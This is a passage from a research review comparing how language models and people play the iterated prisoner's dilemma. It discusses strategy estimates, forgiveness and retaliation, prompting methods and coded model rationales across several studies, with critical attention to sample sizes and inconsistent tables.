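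Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who can chat every round tend to reciprocate with a human but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for reciprocation is stronger than the evidence for unconditional cooperation. TFT's share was 40 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human partner (p = 0.001), while ALLC's was 26 points higher (p = 0.06). The treatments also differed in location and chat time. People played each other in Birmingham with a 40-second chat window, and played GPT-5.2 with chat every round in Lancaster with a 120-second window to allow for delays in the model's replies.

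A 40% share of GRIM among people playing GPT-5.2 without chat doesn't mean that 40% of them held a grudge. When cooperation broke down, the person defected first in 99.6% of cases, so few of them can have been punishing the model for an unprovoked defection. More plausibly, many of them cooperated for a while, defected and then kept defecting. If either player's defection can trigger GRIM, this pattern fits GRIM better than TFT. It departs from GRIM only once, at the first defection, but departs from TFT at least twice, because TFT would have returned to cooperation in the next round.

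### Why GPT-5.2's estimated strategy changed

GPT-5.2's estimated GRIM share was 8% without chat, 43% with chat before the game and 0% with chat every round. Anwar and Georgalos attribute these changes to the histories of play the model encountered. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 89% of games in every treatment, and its shares didn't rise or fall steadily as chat increased. People, however, behaved very differently across the treatments, and a player who responds to its partner will make different moves with different partners even if its strategy stays the same.

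The amount of useful evidence also varied, because the cooperative strategies differ only in the rounds after a defection. The table gives the share of such rounds.

| Treatment | All seven games | Last three games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the game | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| Human partner, chat every round | 28.5% | 19.3% |

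Even these figures overstate how well the data distinguish TFT from GRIM. Suppose a person defects in round three of a five-round game and cooperates in the other four. Rounds four and five both follow a defection, but TFT and GRIM both defect in round four. They differ only in round five, when TFT cooperates and GRIM defects. If the person instead defects from round three to the end, the two strategies never differ. Whether a few people returned to cooperation could therefore shift a large share from one strategy to the other.

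The chat itself may also have changed how GPT-5.2 played. When Anwar and Georgalos classified the strategies stated in the messages, they found that GPT-5.2 announced permanent punishment (GRIM) in 17.2% of its messages when it could chat only before a game, and in 1.6% when it could chat every round. It announced tit-for-tat (TFT) in about 51% of messages in both treatments. A model with only one chance to send a message may threaten harsher punishment and then carry it out, which would raise the GRIM share for a reason other than the game histories. The difference in announcements is too small to explain the whole rise to 43%, although the classifier missed some GRIM statements. Comparing games in which people returned to cooperation after a GRIM announcement with games in which they did so after a TFT announcement would help separate the two explanations.

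### Nicer but less forgiving

GPT-5.2 was nicer than the people it played. The first round gives the fairest comparison, because neither player has seen the other move in that game. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% to 100% of first rounds in each of the seven games, while people cooperated in 58% on average.

The same difference shows in who ended cooperation.

| Treatment | Games in which cooperation broke down | Person defected first, as a share of those games |
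|---|---|---|
| No chat | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Chat before the game | 26.8% | 81.5% |
| Chat every round | 31.7% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.2 defected first in 0.4% of breakdowns without chat (one game out of 378) and in 3% to 13% of breakdowns with chat. In the remaining cases, both players presumably first defected in the same round.

Once a person had defected, however, GPT-5.2 was harsher than human players were. Without chat, it almost always punished the defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in 59% to 66% of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. People punished a defection in 32% to 72% of cases, depending on the treatment, and for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. The games averaged only 4.3 rounds, so many of GPT-5.2's punishments might have lasted longer if the games had.

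A model can be nicer than people but less forgiving, because niceness depends on play before the first defection and forgiveness on play after it. An overall cooperation rate mixes the two traits, so the same unforgiving model would have a high rate with partners who rarely defect and a low rate with partners who often do.

The evidence that GPT-5.2 is less lenient than people is stronger than the evidence that it is slower to forgive someone who has returned to cooperating. Anwar and Georgalos don't separate punishments of people who kept defecting from punishments of people who had stopped. TFT, which best described GPT-5.2's play without chat, also defects to the end against a partner who does the same. TFT's 90% share suggests that the model usually resumed cooperating when the person did. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by contrast, GPT-4 defected nine times against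 an opponent that had gone back to cooperating.

The human figures are also less reliable than the model's, because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first and people therefore had few unprovoked defections to respond to. Many of the defections they faced were probably punishments for their own, and people who think they deserved a punishment may be less inclined to retaliate. The comparison would be fairer if people and GPT-5.2 faced the same scripted defection.

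Chatting every round made play less harsh. Average punishment fell to 0.85 rounds, and people didn't punish at all in 67.9% of cases. In 108 cases where a player had threatened to punish and the partner had just defected, the player carried out the threat only half the time. Anwar and Georgalos describe this as participants bluffing, but nearly all the threats came from the model. GPT-5.2 made threats in 64.1% of its messages in this treatment, compared with 1.6% (about 14 messages) for people. So GPT-5.2 often cooperated after a defection despite having threatened to punish. That may not have been bluffing either, because a player can threaten to punish the next defection and still forgive the last one.

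Exploiting GPT-5.2 was a poor choice because it readily punished defection. Someone who defects once gains 7 points in that round. If the partner then punishes for one round while the person cooperates, the person loses 30 points, or 24 after allowing for the 20% chance that the game has already ended. Punishment therefore deters a single defection if it follows at least 7/24, or 29%, of the time. GPT-5.2 punished far more often than this, while people's lowest rate was 32%. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns an expected 105 points a game, compared with 150 for always cooperating. Participants seem to have learned some of this, as the share of rounds without chat in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

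### GPT-3.5 in games of different value

A model's rank relative to people can also depend on the game. In 2023, Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play each other under the same twelve combinations of reward and continuation probability as the human data above. They ran 250 conversations for each combination at a temperature of 1 and asked control questions before play began. The prompt gave the payoffs, the probability of another round and the goal of earning as much as possible.

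GPT-3.5 cooperated 75% to 82% of the time across the twelve games, while people's cooperation rates ranged from 8% to 89%. With a reward of 32 and a continuation probability of 0.50, the model's cooperation rate was 68 percentage points higher than people's. With a reward of 48 and a continuation probability of 0.95, it was 7 points lower. A study that tested only one of these two games could have concluded that GPT-3.5 is more cooperative than people or less cooperative, depending on the game.

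The estimated strategies were also fairly stable, at least in how rarely the model always defected.

| Strategy | GPT-3.5's estimated share across the twelve games |
|---|---|
| TFT | 13% to 27% |
| GRIM | 5% to 32% |
| ALLC | 8% to 20% |
| WSLS | 4% to 24% |
| ALLD | 4% to 8% |

ALLD's share was only 5% in the game with the lowest reward and continuation probability, where GRIM can't sustain cooperation. Like people, GPT-3.5 often played TFT and GRIM, but it also used WSLS, which people seldom choose.

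The comparison is less direct because Kasberger and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the game could end after any round but always ran it for ten rounds. With a true continuation probability of 0.50, a game has a one in 512 chance of reaching round ten. A player who noticed that the game kept going might reasonably stop believing the stated probability. People's games did end at random, so when the continuation probability was low, their data come mostly from the early rounds. Comparing only first-round moves would avoid both problems.

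### Sensitivity to game length

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) adapted Dal Bó's experiment with human players for six models, with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10. Some games actually ended at random, with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75 of continuing after each round. Others had a known length of one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the random games. The table gives cooperation rates for the one-round games and the games with random endings.

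| Player | Exactly one round | Continuation probability 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| All six models | 16.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
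| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

With these payoffs, GRIM can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. When that probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, people's cooperation rate rose by about 10 percentage points, while the models' overall rate hardly changed.

People also cooperated more when the ending was uncertain: 37.6% of the time with a continuation probability of 0.75, compared with 21.4% in games of exactly four rounds. The models showed a similar gap, at 37.8% and 24.0%, but their gap seems to depend partly on the prompt's wording. A game with a continuation probability of zero is the same as a one-round game, and people treated the two alike. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt described the single round in terms of a continuation probability, mainly because of the two Claude models.

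At a continuation probability of 0.75, the models' average cooperation rate is almost identical to people's. This doesn't show that the models behave like people, because the average combines Claude 3.5, which nearly always cooperated, with o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which nearly always defected. GPT-4o is the only model close to the human rate, and unlike people, it cooperated less at 0.75 than at 0.5.

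The results for individual models come from small samples. The one-round percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so a difference of 3 points is a single decision. The models also played one another, while people played people, so each group's later moves depended on different partners. Zheng and colleagues' evidence that models respond weakly to the continuation probability is therefore more convincing for the models as a group than for any one model. The finding doesn't extend to all models, since Google's Gemini rarely cooperated in tournament games that were likely to end soon.

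To compare models fairly with people, researchers need to vary the reward and continuation probability for both. A model may match people in one game only because it cooperates at a fixed rate that happens to be close to theirs.

### Predicting human moves

A model can predict how people behave without playing that way itself. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this by having models predict human choices. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model trained only to predict text and an aligned version trained further to give responses people approve of.

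The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of play up to a human decision, then measured the probabilities it assigned to the possible moves. They scored the model by how strongly these probabilities correlated with the moves people made. The data included 3,900 human decisions from Akata and colleagues' experiment, half in the prisoner's dilemma and half in the coordination game.

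In these two repeated games, the base model predicted better in 81 pairs and the aligned model in 13, after Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs that gave unusable or very weak predictions. Across all the multi-round games, which also included bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the aligned model in 22. The base models' advantage remained when both models in a pair received the same plain text, so the difference in prompt format doesn't explain it.

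The result reversed in one-shot games, where aligned models won 57 comparisons to 14. They also did better in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, before there was any history. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment pushes models towards predicting how people ought to behave. This helps in simple games, where people are closer to the textbook answer, but hurts in repeated games, where people retaliate and respond to history. The reversal makes it unlikely that alignment simply damaged the models' general abilities.

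In the two repeated games, the typical difference in correlation within a pair was only about 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for the largest. Many pairs came from the same model families, and all predicted the same human decisions, so the 94 comparisons are not independent. Because the measure is a correlation, a model could score well while consistently overestimating how often people cooperate.

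Researchers who use a chat model to simulate human participants are therefore likely to get a distorted baseline in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A base model may be a better substitute, but human data from the same game are better still. The results don't show that alignment makes models less forgiving in their own play, because Shapira and colleagues measured the models' predictions of people's moves. Testing that would require base and aligned versions of the same model to play against an opponent that defects and then returns to cooperation.

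## Measuring the response to each outcome of the last round

Fitting strategies by likelihood requires a list of candidates. A researcher can avoid needing one by measuring separately how often the model cooperates in the opening round and after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. These are the five probabilities that define a memory-one strategy.

One way to measure how a model responds to each outcome is to have it play real games and count how often it cooperates in the next round. If the model cooperated while its opponent defected (CD) 40 times, and it cooperated in the next round 10 of those times, its estimated probability of cooperating after CD is 25%. The other way is to write an outcome into a prompt as though it had just happened, ask for the next move, and repeat the question many times.

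Researchers can count the model's moves after each outcome in real play, but some outcomes may hardly ever occur. They can also invent a history that ends in a given outcome and ask the model for its next move. This gives them as many answers as they want for every outcome, but the model is responding to rounds it never played.

### Asking five models directly

Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt described an interaction "over several rounds" with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and called the moves L (cooperate) and R (defect). It then either identified the round as the first or gave both players' moves and points from the previous one. The model had to answer with one letter and no explanation. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 trials of each situation.

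| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Close to WSLS |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between WSLS and Forgiver |
| Llama | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Close to generous TFT |

With 50 trials, a count of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and a count of 27 with one between 40% and 67%. These ranges only account for variation between repetitions of the same prompt.

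The intermediate counts are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Every model except GPT-5 ran at a temperature of 0, where a model should always give its most likely answer. Llama's 13 cooperative answers after CD therefore probably reflect a near tie between the two letters, where tiny differences in computation could change the answer. The share of cooperative answers could be quite different at a higher temperature. GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort, and the ban on explanations didn't restrict its hidden reasoning.

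The strategy labels are also rough, so it is safer to compare the five probabilities. Pal and colleagues label Gemini WSLS in this experiment, although it cooperated 42% of the time after mutual defection (DD), which is closer to GRIM's 0% than to WSLS's 100%. In another experiment they also report 42%, but label Gemini GRIM.

### What "Forgiver" forgives

Claude matches Forgiver exactly, yet it defected in all 50 trials after CD, when it had cooperated and the opponent had defected. It forgives only by cooperating after DC, when the opponent has cooperated again, and after DD, when both have defected. The most forgiving model differs with the outcome of the last round. Llama was the only model that ever cooperated immediately after CD, while Claude was the most forgiving after DC, and Claude and GPT-5 were equally forgiving after DD.

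These numbers also predict how each model would respond to an opponent that defects once and then always cooperates. Claude would retaliate once and then cooperate again. GPT-4o would never cooperate again, which is how GPT-4 behaved when tested against such an opponent, and Gemini would hardly ever cooperate again. GPT-5 would defect for about two rounds on average (1/0.54). Llama would ignore the defection about a quarter of the time and otherwise retaliate, nearly always for a single round.

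GPT-5 sometimes defects again after DC, which would help it recover from mistakes. Two Forgivers alternate defections indefinitely after one accident. If both players instead use GPT-5's probabilities, the player who erred defects again 46% of the time while the other player retaliates. After this mutual defection, both cooperate in the next round. Cooperation returns after about three rounds on average, counting the mistake.

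### Nash equilibria, partners and rivals

With all five probabilities, a researcher can calculate how a strategy would score against any opponent. Pal and colleagues used these calculations to test for three properties.

- A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can score more against it than it scores against a copy of itself.
- A partner is a Nash equilibrium that also cooperates fully with its copy, so that each earns 3 a round.
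- A rival never scores less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is. ALLD is a rival because nobody can exploit it.

If any of the infinitely many possible opponents can do better than the copy, then one of the 32 memory-one strategies that never act at random can too, so checking those 32 is enough.

In an endless game (stopping probability 0), all five models' strategies are partners. GPT-4o's strategy, GRIM, is also a rival, because an opponent can exploit it only once and one round doesn't affect the average payoff of an endless game. With a stopping probability of 0.01, or 100 rounds on average, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still equilibria, and both strategies are partners.

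The result for endless games provides very little information about forgiveness. A strategy that opens with cooperation, continues it after CC and always defects after CD is a partner whatever it does after DC and DD. An opponent who earns 5 by exploiting it can earn at most 1 in the next round, for an average of at most 3, which is no better than steady cooperation. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all qualify as partners for this reason.

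Claude and GPT-5 then narrowly fail at 0.01, because a constant defector averages (5 + 0.99)/(1 + 0.99), or 3.01, against either of them, instead of 3. Gemini fails because it sometimes opens with a defection. Two copies of it average only 2.96 against each other, while Claude's strategy averages 2.98 against it.

With these payoffs, a generous player can deter a single defection only if it forgives immediately at most a third of the time. Llama passes this test with an estimated rate of 26% (13 of 50 answers), but the uncertainty range is 16% to 40%, so its true rate could be too high to pass.

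### Stating a stopping probability

In another experiment, the prompt replaced "several rounds" with a stated probability (0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5) that the interaction would end after each round. A player should become less tolerant as this probability rises, because it has less future cooperation to lose.

Llama switched from generous TFT to GRIM when the prompt stated any stopping probability. Its cooperation after DC fell from 49 of 50 trials to none, even at a probability of 0.01. At that probability a game lasts 100 rounds on average, which is hardly shorter than "several rounds", so the wording seems to have caused the change, not the expected length of the game. Raising the probability further made almost no difference.

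Claude played Forgiver at every value of the probability. At 0.5, a constant defector would average 3.67 points a round against it. GPT-5 and Gemini responded more sensibly as the probability rose. GPT-5 cooperated after DC in 43 trials at 0.01, then in 42, 39 and, at 0.5, 9. However, just stating the probability of 0.01 had raised its count from 27 to 43. Gemini opened with cooperation less often at higher probabilities.

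Llama's strategy was a partner at all four values, while GPT-5's and Gemini's were not equilibria at any of them. GRIM is an equilibrium throughout this range, so a model that plays it can pass the test without using the number in its prompt. To find out whether a model adapts, a researcher has to look at how its answers change across the values.

GPT-4o's response is uncertain because two tables in the paper's supplement disagree. At a stopping probability of 0.01, it cooperated after mutual defection (DD) in 17 trials according to one table and 41 according to the other. The lower count would put it nearer GRIM, and the higher count nearer WSLS. The tables also disagree for Gemini, though both show its opening cooperation falling.

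When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated in 8 trials, and Llama cooperated in all 50. Llama's cooperation could reflect kindness, a failure to distinguish the two games, or a preference for the letter L, which always meant cooperation and always came first. Swapping the letters would test the last possibility.

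### Raising the cost of cooperation

Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs. Cooperating always earned 10 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. Defecting earned 10 + x against a cooperator and x against a defector, so it always earned x more than cooperating. They tested every whole-number value of x from 0 to 10.

Claude again played Forgiver almost throughout, changing to TFT only at x = 10, where mutual defection and mutual cooperation have the same payoff. This makes it easy to exploit when x is high. Against Forgiver, a constant defector alternately gets 10 + x and x, for an average of 5 + x, which is more than the 10 from mutual cooperation once x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector averages 14 a round and Claude averages 4.5.

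GPT-4o went from WSLS at the lowest costs to GRIM, which protects it much better. Gemini moved towards suspicious GRIM, which opens with defection and cooperates only after CC. GPT-5 gradually cooperated less after DC and DD, and at x = 10 it nearly always defected.

Llama's responses were erratic. It cooperated immediately after CD in 43 trials at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 30 at x = 3. The rise from 13 to 30 is too large to be ordinary sampling error, and no sensible strategy would forgive more readily because forgiving carried a larger penalty. Llama may have been responding to the particular numbers in the prompt.

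### Showing two rounds

After DC, a one-round history doesn't show whether the model defected in retaliation or unprovoked. Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two-round histories, which gave 21 situations including the opening and the second round. The table again gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50, for five especially informative situations.

| Two rounds ago, then last round | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
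|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, CD: opponent defects unprovoked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| CD, DC: model retaliates, opponent cooperates again | 50 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| CC, DC: model defects unprovoked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 50 |
| DC, CD: model exploits, opponent retaliates | 0 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| CD, CC: opponent exploits, then both cooperate | 0 | 47 | 43 | 50 | 50 |

Claude always cooperated after retaliating against an opponent who then cooperated again, but never after its own unprovoked defection. The one-round test had combined these cases into a single score of 50 out of 50. In the longer test, then, Claude forgave a reformed opponent but showed no remorse for breaking cooperation itself. (It did cooperate in round two after defecting in round one, so this doesn't hold everywhere.)

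GPT-5 never cooperated after CD in the one-round test. With two rounds visible, it cooperated in 46 of 50 trials when the opponent had defected in retaliation for GPT-5's own defection. After an opponent's defection, Llama cooperated 26% of the time when the prompt showed one round, 6% when the defection came in round one of a game now in its second round, and 76% when the defection followed mutual cooperation.

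In its last and strangest row, Claude defected after mutual cooperation because the opponent had exploited it one round earlier. A Forgiver would never reach this history, because it would have retaliated in the round after it was exploited. The prompt gave Claude a past move that it probably wouldn't have made, so its answer may not be good evidence of how it plays its own games.

The longer histories also changed which strategies were partners. Those of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 qualified, while those of Gemini and Llama were neither equilibria nor rivals. Llama's strategy was so generous that an opponent could average about 3.7 a round against it by alternating defection and cooperation.

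### From answers to games

Real games between the five models provide only a weak check on these answers. In the ten-round games, one for each of the 15 pairings, GPT-5 defected in a known last round and no model defected otherwise. This fits the answers for the opening and for CC. Even Gemini always opened with cooperation, though it had done so in only 82% of trials. At that rate, it would cooperate in all 12 of its openings across the two versions of the game about 9% of the time. No round followed a defection, so the games don't test the other three probabilities.

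Pal and colleagues also ran tournaments, in which they calculated the scores that the inferred strategies would earn against one another. They held one for each of 15 experiments: the baseline, the four stopping probabilities, nine payoff settings and one with the instruction to "play like a pro". (Other added sentences pushed most models towards ALLD or much greater cooperation.)

Pal and colleagues report in the main text that Claude comes first in 12 of the 15 tournaments when each strategy also plays its copy, and in 11 when it doesn't. They conclude that Forgiver succeeds. But in the supplement's score tables, which include games against copies, Claude comes first in only seven tournaments, two of them ties, and last in two. The tables are more believable because Claude does badly in them exactly where Forgiver is easy to exploit. At x = 9, for example, Gemini's strategy averages 13.6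 against Claude's, which averages 5.0.

In the baseline tournament, GPT-5 beats Claude by 14.9793 to 14.9792. Strategies that open with cooperation and keep cooperating after mutual cooperation (CC) all earn 3 points a round against each other, so this ranking depends entirely on how they handle Gemini's occasional opening defection. A tournament with more defectors or more mistakes would be a better test of how well the strategies forgive and retaliate.

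### Counting moves in live tournaments

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros used the counting method in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Six of their seven tournaments began with two copies each of ten classical strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. The classical strategies included TFT, GRIM, WSLS, a random player and a Bayesian player that tried to identify its opponent and choose the best reply. All 24 players met one another, making 276 matches. Strategies with higher average scores then gained copies, while lower-scoring ones lost them. Each tournament had five such phases.

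Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round and lasted at most 30 rounds. The prompt stated this probability, the usual payoffs and the goal of maximizing the total score, and listed up to 20 earlier rounds. The models wrote a short rationale before choosing C or D. In one tournament, the researchers put a random player back into the population at every phase. The seventh tournament had four copies each of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player.

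The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the newer models cooperated after each outcome.

| Tournament | Model | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% stopping | GPT-4o mini | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| 10% stopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| 25% stopping | GPT-4o mini | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| 25% stopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| 75% stopping | GPT-4o mini | 16.7 | No cases | No cases |
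| 75% stopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, random player returns | GPT-4o mini | 23.4 | 45.1 | 11.6 |
| 10%, random player returns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.0 | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| 10%, mostly language models | GPT-4o mini | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| 10%, mostly language models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| 10%, mostly language models | Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving after every kind of defection, and GPT-4o mini was always more likely than Gemini to cooperate right after an opponent had exploited it. The order of the models seems more reliable than the percentages. After mutual cooperation (CC), all three cooperated at least 98% of the time, except Gemini in the 75% tournament.

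#### How few cases some percentages represent

GPT-4o mini made only 194 moves in the 75% tournament before dying out. It retaliated five times after being exploited, so its 16.7% cooperation rate in that situation appears to be one cooperation in six cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Some of Gemini's zeros also rest on little evidence. It made about 1,380 moves in that tournament and cooperated in 2.2% of them, or about 30. Since it never cooperated after any outcome, all 30 must have been opening moves. Only a quarter of matches continued past each round, so its responses to CC and CD together probably rest on about eight cases. Gemini clearly defected almost all the time, but the tournament provides very little evidence about how it treats a cooperative partner in a second round.

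Even in the largest tournament, some percentages are based on few cases. Claude 3 Haiku made roughly a third of the 12,355 language model moves there, but defected in only 4.2% of its own. Its percentages after DC and DD, the two outcomes in which it had defected, are therefore based on fewer than 200 cases combined.

#### The effect of opponents

A change in these percentages doesn't necessarily mean the model changed its strategy. Tit-for-two-tats never changes its rule, but on average it cooperates after CD 91% of the time against an opponent who defects at random in 10% of rounds, 67% against one who defects at random in half of them, and 50% against ALLD.

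GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate after CD rose from 15.5% to 47.3% when most of its opponents were language models. The rise may reflect strategic adaptation, which is how Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret similar shifts in Gemini, but it could also occur if the model followed one rule throughout and met fewer repeated defections. Separate percentages for each opponent would help distinguish the two explanations.

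The number of surviving copies is even weaker evidence, because the researchers ran each tournament only once. Gemini's growth from 2 copies to 16 in the tournament with a 75% chance of stopping was very large. But in the tournament with mostly language models, the final difference between Claude's 5 copies and GPT-4o mini's 3 could easily be luck.

### Which method to trust

Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated immediately after CD when asked directly, while Claude 3 Haiku did so 62.6% of the time in live games. The studies differed in method, model, temperature, the names of the moves, the length of the history and whether the model wrote out its reasoning, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

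Pal and colleagues object that Payne and Alloui-Cros's percentages only summarise behaviour, because the models could respond to the whole history. This is true, but their own two-round experiment raises the same problem for direct questions. Claude, GPT-5 and Llama gave very different answers to the same last-round outcome once the prompt included the round before it. Answers to a one-round prompt therefore may not predict play over a long game.

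Direct questions are better for finding out whether a model distinguishes between outcomes at all, especially those that cooperative players rarely reach. Counting better predicts play against similar opponents, provided that every percentage comes with its number of cases. A researcher can also lengthen the history gradually, as in *The Memory Curse*.

The most useful check would combine the methods on one model. The researcher would ask the model for its response to each outcome of the last round, then use the answers to simulate games against an opponent that defects after a period of cooperation and can punish. The model would then play the same opponent under the same settings, with the full history visible. If its moves after the first defection differ from the simulated ones, the memory-one strategy omits something that affects how the model plays.

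## Reading strategy from a model's reasoning

A player's moves alone may not show whether it keeps defecting to punish an earlier defection, to exploit an opponent who never retaliates, or to protect itself against another defection. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4 gave no reasoning, so only its moves could be examined. Other studies had models write out their reasoning before each move, and some researchers have examined a model's internal computation for signs of how it represents its opponent.

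### Written reasons in the tournaments

For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros had Claude 3 Haiku and a version of Gemini Flash code a random tenth of the 31,949 rationales written by the playing models. The coders marked whether each rationale mentioned how long the match might last and whether it included a hypothesis about the opponent.

Gemini coded 78% of the rationales as mentioning the horizon, and Claude coded 76%. The coders differed more on the opponent, with 73% for Gemini and 86% for Claude. Gemini counted only explicit guesses, such as that the opponent was playing TFT, while Claude counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for the horizon and 0.60 for the opponent.

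The table shows how often the models cooperated when their rationale did or didn't mention the horizon, using only the cases where the coders agreed.

| Chance of stopping | Gemini, mentioned | Gemini, not mentioned | OpenAI, mentioned | OpenAI, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 85% | 93% | 87% |
| 25% | 63% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| 75% | 1 of 146 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| 10%, random player returns | 93% | 14% (3 of 22) | 89% | 73% |

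Gemini's drop in cooperation at 25% could come from mixing two versions of the model, although it looks as if the model defected because it thought about the short horizon. Gemini's 218 cases in that row are more than a tenth of all the moves in the 25% tournament with newer models, so they must include the older Gemini as well. The older version cooperated 47% of the time and the newer one 77%, so mixing them could produce the drop if the older one also mentioned the horizon more often.

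Discussing the opponent was more strongly linked to retaliation. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when the rationale modelled the opponent and never when it didn't, though there were only about 23 cases without modelling. For Gemini, the figures were 97% and 85%. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that modelling the opponent matters to the decision. However, a rationale for retaliating will usually mention the defection, and Claude counted such a mention as modelling, so the coding may produce part of the link.

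Neither code records why a model defected, but some rationales give a reason. After eight rounds of mutual defection, Gemini wrote that the opponent would probably defect again and that cooperating risked getting nothing, which is protection rather than punishment. Claude 3 Haiku defected against the random player to get the high payoff from exploiting a cooperator. A few selected examples can't show how common each reason was, but recoding the published rationales for punishment, exploitation and protection could.

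### Fifteen kinds of reason

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used finer categories. Models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, both as single rounds and under arrangements meant to sustain cooperation, such as repetition. GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind each decision and marked which of 15 justifications it contained. The table groups these justifications by subject.

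| Subject | Justifications |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | Own payoff, total payoff, equal payoffs, beating the other player, avoiding risk |
| The other player | Reciprocity, influencing later behaviour, trust, uncertainty about intentions |
| Strategy | Equilibrium play, exploring against exploiting known options, being easy to read, reasoning on several dimensions |
| Rules and norms | Following social norms, misunderstanding the rules |

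Models most often justified their decisions by citing their own payoff and equilibrium play. In repeated games, they frequently mentioned trust and influencing the other player. Reciprocity, which covers both rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, appeared only occasionally, mostly in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests the models saw retaliation more as a way to shape future behaviour than as repayment for the past, although the frequencies combine all four games.

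The categories still don't separate punishment from exploitation. "Own payoff" fits both a player who exploits a cooperator and one who cooperates to protect future earnings. GPT-5.2 could mark several reasons for one decision, and Tewolde and colleagues break the results down by model, game and arrangement, not by the move that followed. In describing their method, they don't mention checking GPT-5.2's labels against human coders. GPT-5.2 was also one of the players, so it judged some of its own reasoning.

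### Saying tit-for-tat and playing something else

In the tournament with a 75% chance of stopping after each round, Gemini opened one match with cooperation and described its plan as "often referred to as 'Tit-for-Tat'". It also used Axelrod's terms nice, retaliatory and forgiving. Tit-for-Tat cooperates after mutual cooperation, but Gemini never did so in the few matches of that tournament that continued after a round of mutual cooperation. It wrote a new rationale for every move, so it was not bound to follow an earlier plan.

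TFT is the most famous strategy for this game, and a model can name it from memory. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this by swapping the payoffs so that the move called "cooperate" became the selfish one. When the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo still chose "cooperate" in the first round of all 20 runs in each condition. In the reasoning Ong quotes from the swapped version, both models cited TFT as a strategy that starts by cooperating. Under the swapped payoffs, a TFT player would open with the move called "defect".

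Writing out the reasoning may have strengthened the recall. In a version that kept the familiar words but left out the game's name, GPT-4o switched to "defect" under the swapped payoffs in 14 of 20 runs without written reasoning and 7 of 20 with it. The samples are small. Ong also measured only opening moves, so we don't know whether either model would have copied its opponent in later rounds.

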